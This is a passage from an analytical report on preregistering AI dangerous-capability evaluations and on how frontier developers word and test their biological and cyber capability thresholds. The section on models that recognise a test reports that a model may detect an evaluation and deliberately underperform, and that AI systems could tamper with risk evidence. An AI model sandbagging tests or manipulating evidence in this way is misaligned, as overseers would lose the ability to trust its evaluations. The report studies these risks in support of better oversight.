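Researchers have also preregistered a large uplift trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe. Half of the participants had only ordinary internet access. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from.

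Before the participants started, the team registered its primary outcome as completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models managed this (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). If the team had not registered an outcome, it could have presented growing cells as its main result, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the control group. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, that difference was statistically significant.

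Hong and colleagues changed some of their plans and disclosed the changes. They switched to a different statistical test because so few participants had succeeded. They also cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little DNA to work with. They made both changes before learning which participants were in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour one answer. AI developers could do the same in uplift trials by hiding group assignments from anyone allowed to amend the criteria.

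But the result is weak evidence that the models were safe. The team had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. After seeing the data, the team also combined all five tasks in a new analysis and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

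A developer therefore could not treat "no significant difference" as ruling out unacceptable uplift. It would need to state in advance the largest uplift it could accept, and then show that the true uplift was probably smaller. Medical researchers do something similar in noninferiority trials, where they must show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin they set beforehand.

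The choice of tasks can matter as much as the analysis plan. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices solved biology problems on a computer, and those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The trials also differed in other ways, so the tasks may not explain all of the difference in their results. But a developer that registered only one kind of task could follow its plan faithfully and reach a very different assessment of the risk than if it had registered the other.

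### Where AI evaluation differs

AI evaluators face the same choices in analyzing data as other scientists, including the forking paths that Gelman and Loken described, and they often have a stake in the answer. A registered report greatly reduces a scientist's stake, because the journal accepts the plan before the results are known and will publish them whatever they show. Nobody can promise a developer that it may release its model whatever a dangerous-capability evaluation finds, because the evaluation is meant to inform that decision. The developer therefore still has a motive to reinterpret the result, so it needs to register in advance what it will decide for each possible result, as well as how it will analyze the data.

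*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes preregistration for "gates", the checks that an AI system must pass before deployment. Evaluators would fix the success criteria, labelling rules and analysis plan in advance, so that nobody could adjust a threshold to suit the results. They would also state how they trade off blocking safe systems against letting risky ones through. The paper does not include a trial of the idea. Hong and colleagues did run a registered trial, but no developer's release of a model depended on it.

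AI developers are more like drug companies than psychologists, because drug companies also own the product being tested and can lose a lot of money if a trial fails. Industry had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials that Kaplan and Irvin examined, and nearly all of those trials still failed to show a benefit. This is encouraging, but a public institute had funded the trials and often helped to run them. A developer that tests its own model has no such partner unless it invites one.

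A developer that owns the model it tests also finds it harder to prove that it registered its plan before testing. A drug trial cannot produce results before patients enrol, and public records help outsiders spot late registration. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that investigators had registered 92 of 559 trials only after completing them. A developer could test its model privately, register a plan the next day and then present a later run as its first, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

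Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to reduce p-hacking in research that uses language models to label data. The researcher chooses the prompts and settings using existing models and registers them, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the model's developer could have tuned the prompts to it, because it had not been released when they were registered.

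Thomas and colleagues tried registering a study plan before the release of the model they would use. They chose two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days to say which day had fewer calories. The researchers registered their plan in March 2026, six days before the release of Grok 4.20, and then ran the tasks on that model. Seven combinations of task, prompt and settings had produced a false effect on the previous model, but six of them produced none on Grok 4.20. Across 20 models, about 73 percent of false effects disappeared with the next model.

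That figure needs care because the threshold for a false effect was low. On the food diaries, about a quarter of results met it, so if meeting it were pure luck, roughly three-quarters of those would have failed on the next model. But this also supports the method, since it suggests that luck produced many of the false effects and that testing on a new model exposes them.

A developer could preregister its safety tests before it finishes training a model. Outside evaluators could do the same more convincingly, because they normally cannot access a model until the developer lets them. They would not have to wait long for a new release, at least for a broad class of models. Thomas and colleagues calculated an average wait of 14.5 days for the next eligible release from four major developers.

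The pace of model releases is also a problem for long trials. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, and the participants got access to both. A registration that names a single model can go out of date before the results are in. Thomas and colleagues recommend defining a class of models precisely enough that a third party could decide whether any new release belongs to it, and saying beforehand what will happen when a new family of models appears.

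Some details of a safety test would be dangerous to publish. A complete plan for a bioweapons evaluation could reveal which steps are hardest and how to get past them. Even for Hong and colleagues' trial, an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts had to authorise publication.

A technique from ordinary AI research might help developers preregister test plans that are too hazardous to publish. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts before collecting results from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It identified each version of the plan with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A developer could publish only the hash and give the plan itself to a regulator or auditor, who could later confirm that it had not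 changed. The hash would not show whether the developer had already run the test in private.

Trying another prompt costs far less than running another clinical trial, so testers may have tried dozens before they register one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore asks researchers to disclose how many versions of a prompt they explored, which models they used and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. It also asks them to decide in advance how to count refusals, since scoring a refusal as a failure can hide a model's ability to do the task. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, asks whether the evaluators published their plan, including how they would choose the tasks, before they built the test.

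## How a capability threshold is written, and what makes it vague

Registering a pass criterion fixes the score that counts, but the developer still has to show how that score relates to the danger it is worried about. The capability threshold links the two, and in most safety frameworks it is a sentence or two of ordinary English.

### From a limit on harm to a test score

In principle, a developer can start with a risk threshold and derive its other limits from it. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model without extra safeguards would exceed the risk threshold. The developer then sets an early-warning level somewhat lower, to leave time to act, and uses the test score that corresponds to that level as the pass criterion.

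*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model the ways an AI system could cause harm, and identify the capabilities that would push the risk over the limit. The paper found that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may not get access to the model or society may improve its defences.

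The hospital ransomware case can illustrate the arithmetic, with invented numbers. Suppose 200 gangs each attack one hospital network a year. Without AI, 1 percent of them succeed, and each success does $20 million of damage. Expected damage is likelihood times severity, added up over all the gangs:

200 × 0.01 × $20 million = $40 million a year

The developer decides that its model may add at most $100 million a year to this damage. If the model raises each gang's chance of success to *p*, the added damage is 200 × (*p* − 0.01) × $20 million, which reaches $100 million when *p* is 3.5 percent. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to raise a gang's chance of success from 1 percent to 3.5 percent.

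The developer expects *p* to grow by up to 40 percent before it can test again, so it sets its early-warning level at 2.5 percent. If the developer judges that a model able to take over four of the 20 simulated networks would give a real gang about that chance, a model passes only if it takes over fewer than four.

The same calculation shows how much safeguards matter. If monitoring kept four-fifths of the gangs from using the model, *p* could rise to 13.5 percent before the added damage reached the limit. But if there were 400 gangs and no monitoring, the capability threshold would fall to 2.25 percent. The developer can't learn how many gangs there are by testing the model, and governments may know more about that.

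Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because risk estimates are so uncertain. They want companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, since test results are much less uncertain. Some laws also use a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Training compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

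A risk threshold also depends on how it treats harms of different sizes and what period it covers. A 1 percent chance of a $10 billion attack and ten certain attacks costing $10 million each have the same expected damage, but many people would consider the first worse. Regulators who limit deaths often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

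Splitting a risk into parts can also loosen the overall limit. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three rocket launch hazards, or 90 in a million in total. They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A developer that divided cyberattacks into ten scenarios and allowed $100 million of added damage for each would have accepted up to $1 billion in total.

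### Safety buffers and early warnings

Developers need early warnings because they run full assessments only occasionally, and models can improve a lot in between. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels." It sets an alert threshold slightly below each one to catch models that might reach the critical level before the next assessment. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is, and may also consider expert opinion. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies the risk and prepares a response, which usually includes stronger safeguards.

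In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels", which mark smaller harms. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tracked level covers help with attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Tracked levels are easy to confuse with alert thresholds, but a model that reaches one may already be dangerous, rather than only getting close to danger as it may be at an alert threshold.

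The safety buffer is the gap between the early-warning level and the threshold. It must cover the improvement a developer expects between tests, plus some allowance for weak elicitation. For example, if a developer tests again whenever effective compute (a measure that combines training computation with gains in efficiency) has grown fourfold, a sixfold buffer would leave a margin of 1.5 times for error.

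Anthropic used a sixfold buffer in its first policy but dropped it in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. The company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. Its account of the science is fair, but a developer that judges a model to be "sufficiently far" from a threshold still relies on some buffer, and without a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether that buffer has shrunk.

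Google's framework has a different weakness in that Google may update an alert threshold after seeing a model reach it. It may do this if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable, because some alarms will be false.

### Three thresholds compared

The table breaks down three current thresholds: Anthropic's for known types of chemical and biological weapons, the Critical cybersecurity level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google's critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

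| | Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Google: cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | The model, "without human intervention" | Not specified |
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" | Provide "sufficient uplift" with "high impact" attacks |
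| Scale | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Compared with | Not specified | Not specified | A world without generative AI |

Under a second criterion, which the table leaves out, a model also reaches OpenAI's level if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

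#### Anthropic's "significantly help"

An uplift trial is the obvious way to show that a model is below Anthropic's threshold, but the word "significantly" in that threshold could mean either that the model's help is large or that it is statistically detectable. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would show that the models are below the threshold only on the statistical reading, because it was too small to rule out a large effect. Anthropic's 2025 trial had a limit of 2.8×, but its current policy contains no comparable figure.

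The wording also leaves out what to compare the model with. A model will seem to help more if the control group has only the internet than if it can also use other chatbots. If the comparison is with publicly available tools, the measured help could shrink as other chatbots improve, even while weapons become easier to make. OpenAI avoids this in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021.

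Anthropic is much more specific about novel weapons. That threshold applies if a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists (a note gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number). The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A trial would be difficult and expensive, but experts could agree on what it should measure.

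The older threshold could have notes like these too. Its vagueness matters less for now, because Anthropic already plans to maintain its stricter ASL-3 protections against that threat.

#### OpenAI's "many hardened real-world critical systems"

To rule out OpenAI's Critical level, testers need evidence against both routes. For the first, they need to know how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, but the table that sets out both levels doesn't explain how these differ from "hardened" ones. The table also describes the risk at the Critical level in terms of exploits for "all software", a condition much harder to meet than "many" systems.

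OpenAI applied this wording to its Astra model in 2026. In August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, as it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and by September it had decided that the model met the threshold. In expert-led testing, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Two products could count as "many" because a single browser can run on a huge number of computers.

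OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) paraphrases the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws across many "well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. This is looser than the framework, which requires that the systems be critical and that nobody intervene at all. The paraphrase was part of a public announcement and did not amend the framework, but a tester using it could find that a model had reached the threshold when a tester using the original wording would not. OpenAI chose the cautious conclusion, but the ambiguity would have made the opposite conclusion easy to defend.

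#### Google's "additional expected harm"

Google's capability threshold contains a risk threshold, because expected harm combines likelihood and severity, but Google gives no figure for it. A test score alone could not show that a model is below the threshold, because Google would also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. The phrase "sufficient uplift" does not make the threshold more precise, since it means enough uplift to add that harm. Google's glossary does not define "severe", whereas OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

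Google's threshold for automating AI research is easier to test. A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google could show that a model is below the threshold by identifying one such team whose work the model can't do.

#### Who decides

At all three companies, insiders make the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans go ahead. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the assessment.

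OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject them. A board committee oversees these decisions. Google assigns decisions on external releases to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name.

### How often thresholds are measurable

METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, recording which of nine elements each one contained and quoting the relevant passages. Unlike most of the others, the frameworks of xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, heavily emphasized quantitative benchmarks. Eight of the twelve included conditions for halting development, and seven covered elicitation.

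METR did not grade how clear the thresholds were, so it counted a threshold like "significantly help" the same as a numerical one. The assessment of twelve developers that judged many commitments too vague to check is better evidence on clarity. Both sources predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. According to METR's comparison, developers that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they have to write the next threshold before they have a model that crosses it. Anthropic had similarly committed to defining the tests for its next safety level in advance, but dropped that commitment in March 2025 because its thresholds no longer fell into neat levels.

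### Vague terms and exact numbers

The main criticism of vague terms, as with "defended" in the hospital case, is that a developer can reinterpret a threshold after seeing the results without changing a word of its framework. If a model exploits eight products, the developer can decide that "many" means ten. Outsiders may suspect that it chose the definition to suit the result, but they can't prove it.

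Vagueness can also make a framework less informative. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi studied the new policy's exact text less closely than usual, thinking it mattered less because the policy's basic design principle was flexibility. Anthropic's first policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and promised a pause if the company could not provide them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that risks are under control and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

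Developers have reasons for avoiding numbers. Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of AI risk is still developing. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests because they could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve in advance.

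Developers can also manipulate the numbers. Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold stops a company from deciding in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, but gives it a reason to produce a low estimate. In the ransomware example, a developer that assumed 200 gangs when there were 400 would halve its estimate of the added damage, and the result would still look rigorous. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or splitting the estimate into stages and giving each stage to a different person, so that someone who estimates only how hard it is to obtain a pathogen, for example, has less control over the final figure.

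A threshold can include an exact number and still leave unclear what should be measured. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision addressed the case where AI tools speed up research dramatically but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

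One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is that it produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm it.

These are good reasons not to base a decision on one number, but they don't justify leaving terms undefined. A developer can say who the attackers are, what they could do without the model and how much harm counts as severe, as Anthropic largely did for novel weapons. If tests change quickly, the developer can keep the general threshold and write a new pass criterion shortly before testing each model.

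For OpenAI's cyber threshold, such a criterion might list 20 widely used products, fix the model's budget for attacking each one, and define "many" as working exploits in at least five. A model that broke only a browser and an operating system would fall below this limit, even though attackers could do enormous damage with those two exploits. The developer could therefore let its experts decide that a model below the limit has still crossed the threshold, but not let them clear a model above it. This would sometimes hold back a safe model, but it would prevent the developer from using expert judgement to excuse a bad result.

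## Whether AI risk science can support thresholds set in advance

A developer can define every term in its threshold and still have no good reason for the number it chose. To defend the number, it needs a test that measures the ability it is worried about, evidence of how scores on that test relate to real-world harm, and reason to expect that the test and the evidence will still be valid when it runs the test. Developers don't have enough of any of these, and they have less in biology than in cybersecurity.

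### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic called its position on biology in February 2026 a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A model that answers virology questions well may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory.

Quick tests are much better at clearing weak models than at identifying dangerous ones. A model that gives wrong answers about growing a virus, even after careful elicitation, probably can't coach anyone through the work. If the answers are right, testers learn only that the model has overcome one obstacle to giving that help. A pass criterion based on such a test is useful until a model exceeds it, but after that the developer learns very little from running the test.

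Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could show its evidence to governments and rival developers and persuade them to act. It found that its own uncertainty was enough to justify its own safeguards, but made a weak case for convincing others that they needed some. In an October update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly called the evidence on AI and biological weapons "limited and contested" and warned that laboratory evaluations may miss much of what makes real weapons development difficult.

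### What the largest laboratory trial settled

Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial with 153 novices was the largest public attempt to go further than the quick tests. The participants, mostly undergraduates, received goals and safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Hardly anyone completed the three central tasks, with or without AI.

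The rest of the data is harder to interpret. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Readers can cite either the early steps or the final results, depending on whether they expect AI to be dangerous.

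The models were also old by the time the results came out. Participants began in June 2025 with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3, among others. They had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6, two versions after 4.1. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools and more practised users could change the outcome.

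Computer-based tests are faster but can lead to the opposite conclusion. Zhang and colleagues gave novices the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent with only the internet, while experts average about 22 percent. A developer that had set its limit at expert level on this test would have found that novices with AI exceeded it, whereas one that had used Hong and colleagues' central tasks would have found no detectable difference.

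*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. It recommends separately measuring the ability to find information, plan an experiment, troubleshoot, carry out the physical work and recover from failure. This would help a developer specify which of these abilities its threshold concerns, though the developer would still have to work out how much harm follows from each.

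### From a test score to an estimate of harm

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to connect a biology test to harm. It considers a single attacker or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people with enough skill by the share who would try, the chance that an attack spreads, and the deaths that would follow.

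Righetti then asks what would change if AI crossed two thresholds. AI would cross the first if a randomised trial found that it enabled an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It would cross the second if an expert panel judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. If AI crossed both and nobody added safeguards, the number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000.

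Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own figures. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* separately surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about a wider risk, any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and about a somewhat different set of AI capabilities.

| Source | Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | With the AI capabilities |
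|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Survey, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The central estimates all rise five- to sevenfold. The ranges in brackets, which are meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time, are far wider than that. In Righetti's model, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the second figure could be from 1,200 to 305,000. If a government set a limit of 1 percent a year, Righetti's central estimate would equal it, but the true risk could be as low as a seventh of the limit or as high as 13 times the limit.

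Agreement between the central estimates is only modestly reassuring, because the forecasters relied on the same limited evidence. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that nobody can check a model of this kind against past attacks, since there have been almost no successful sophisticated attacks in modern times.

Even so, a threshold like Righetti's would have made Hong and colleagues' trial more useful, because a stated limit, unlike the phrase "significantly help", gives an answer that people can argue about. Righetti's limit is an absolute increase of ten percentage points. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling in the odds of success, but a rough 95 percent interval for the difference between the two groups runs from ten points lower with AI to seven points higher. By that standard, the models of mid-2025 were below the laboratory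 part of the threshold. The trial matches the threshold only loosely, since most participants had not yet graduated, the virus was harmless and simpler to make than influenza, and a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks.

#### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cybersecurity has more data, because attacks happen every day. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. For ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, they started with a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. They assumed ten gangs, each attacking 200 businesses a year, succeeding 6.4 percent of the time and doing about $0.8 million of damage per success:

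10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Each figure is uncertain. The low estimates for ransom and recovery costs add up to $0.35 million per attack, and the high estimates add up to $1.9 million. Changing only those costs moves the yearly total from about $45 million to $243 million, before any effect of AI is included.

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if a model could solve particular benchmark tasks. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to supply 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

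Because this was so laborious, the team simulated the experts for the other eight kinds of attack, using a language model to play five different specialists. On ransomware, the one case with both kinds of estimate, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in places more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. In the risk models, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine cases and appeared to lower it in the other two. The team attributes these apparent falls partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that other experts could see precisely where they disagree.

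Anterola and colleagues went further and estimated that public access to the most advanced models of mid-2026 could add $67.9 billion a year to cyber damage. They scaled this from a $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other inputs themselves. The $67.9 billion figure also doesn't account for AI that helps defenders. When they assumed that better defences would cancel three-quarters of the extra harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total fell to $30.7 billion.

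They therefore make only one strong claim, that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm. The claim held across the whole range of estimates for cybercrime, though it still depends on the inputs they didn't vary. It shows that a very uncertain risk model can sometimes support a yes-or-no decision, but only when the estimate is far from the limit. Developers most need help when an AI model is close to the limit.

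*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a workshop of 22 experts found no consensus on how to model AI risk. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is. Most current models assume that their factors are independent, although a criminal gang that gets better at breaking into a network will probably also get better at moving through it. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related like this.

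### How quickly tests wear out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Anterola and colleagues, this has already happened to a test OpenAI used, a set of long written questions about creating biological threats. ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory protocols, is close to saturation. The Virology Capabilities Test is not, since the best models score about 52 percent, but GPT-4o scored about 30 percent in 2024, which was already above the expert average.

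Models can start passing harder tests almost as quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, completed it in six of ten attempts. A developer that wrote its plan in February might reasonably have set a threshold that no model it knew of could reach, then seen a model cross it two months later.

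Forecasts of when models will reach a threshold have been poor too. In the survey of 46 experts, most expected the relevant capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the survey, reports that OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of top virologists on a troubleshooting test.

Forecasters overestimated the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. Experts and superforecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the control group would complete the central tasks, but both groups fell well short. Experts therefore underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests and overestimated how well people would do when using them in a laboratory. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a developer can't correct for both by making every threshold stricter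 or looser.

A developer can shorten the forecast by writing each pass criterion only a few weeks before it is needed. It can also decide beforehand how to interpret saturation, which occurs when a model gets nearly everything right on a test. If this happens on the last available test, the developer can no longer rule out the danger, and it should not be free to discard the test and continue as before.

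### Models that recognise a test

A rule-out also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated and might then underperform, so a low score may not show that a model lacks a skill. A high score remains good evidence of the skill unless the model cheated.

Anthropic's uplift trials with experts show how difficult this is to resolve. Anterola and colleagues report an uplift of 1.82× for Opus 4 and 1.97× for Opus 4.5, against a preregistered limit of 2×. These figures are not comparable with the 2.53× from the earlier planning trial, because the expert trials scored laboratory protocols. Opus 4.6 was then slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

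The newer model may have been worse at this task. The difference may also have been chance, since the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals. Or the model may have recognised that it was being tested and underperformed. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility because recent system cards describe growing awareness of testing, though they have no direct evidence that Opus 4.6 did this. But clearing the model would also require evidence that it didn't, which a preregistered limit does not provide.

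In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot make guarantees about a technology that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also expects that AI may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that developers then check whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

Registering a test plan does not prevent a model from recognising the test, and publishing the full plan could make recognition more likely if the plan ended up in a later model's training data. A developer can state in advance that a low score will not rule out the capability being tested if there are signs that the model recognised the test. It would have to specify those signs, because otherwise it could overlook them when it liked the score.

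### The case for fixing thresholds now

One argument for acting now is that developers are already making these decisions, with or without agreed numbers. Anterola and colleagues compare two releases from April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI treated the model as having reached its High cyber threshold and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Anthropic could choose to restrict the model but its policy did not require it to.

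Differences like this put pressure on the stricter company. If its rival can release a more capable model without triggering anything, it has a reason to loosen its own rules. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose common minimum thresholds, which any company could exceed:

- For cyberattacks, a model would reach the threshold if it completed The Last Ones even once with a budget of 100 million tokens.
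- For automated AI research, it would do so if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.
- For biology, they describe what a threshold should look like but decline to set one, because no existing test is unsaturated, widely accepted and able to cover the whole process from planning to attack.

Other proposals start from the harm. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of intolerable risk to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban these weapons outright instead of asking states to manage them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with signatories around the world, calls for clear and verifiable limits of the same kind for AI. California's law on frontier AI defines catastrophic risk partly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

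A society can choose limits like these without waiting for better tests, because how much harm to accept is a question about values. It should probably choose them before anyone knows which companies a given limit would hurt. But a developer can't tell from a limit of 50 deaths what score on a virology test is too high. To work that out, the developer needs the kind of model that Righetti and Murray and colleagues built, and the estimates from such models are uncertain.

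### The case for waiting

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary.

This caution has considerable merit. A threshold set too early can mislead in either direction. If it is too high, a developer can cite a passing score as proof of safety when the test has missed the danger. If it is too low, staff spend time on safeguards against a minor risk and come under pressure to find reasons why the model hasn't really crossed the threshold. Changing a published threshold also looks like backsliding, even when the change is right.

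Another reason to wait is that the people most committed to measuring AI risk are so cautious about their own results. Murray and colleagues don't want anyone to base decisions on their exact figures, and Anterola and colleagues would not set a biology threshold even though setting thresholds was the purpose of their work. A developer that picked a precise limit on biological risk would be claiming to know more than these researchers do.

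Waiting to set thresholds makes sense only if the evidence will improve, and some of it may get worse. To measure what AI adds, researchers need to know what attackers can do without it. Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to establish as criminals adopt AI in ways that leave no record. Laboratory trials will probably keep finishing after better models have replaced the ones they tested. A company that postpones its criteria until the science matures can also keep deciding for itself that the science isn't mature yet.

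### What a developer can fix while the science is immature

Both sides mostly argue about the numerical threshold. A developer that can't defend a number can still decide who has to prove what, how it will test the next model, and what it will do if the results are unclear, because none of these decisions requires an accurate estimate of the danger.

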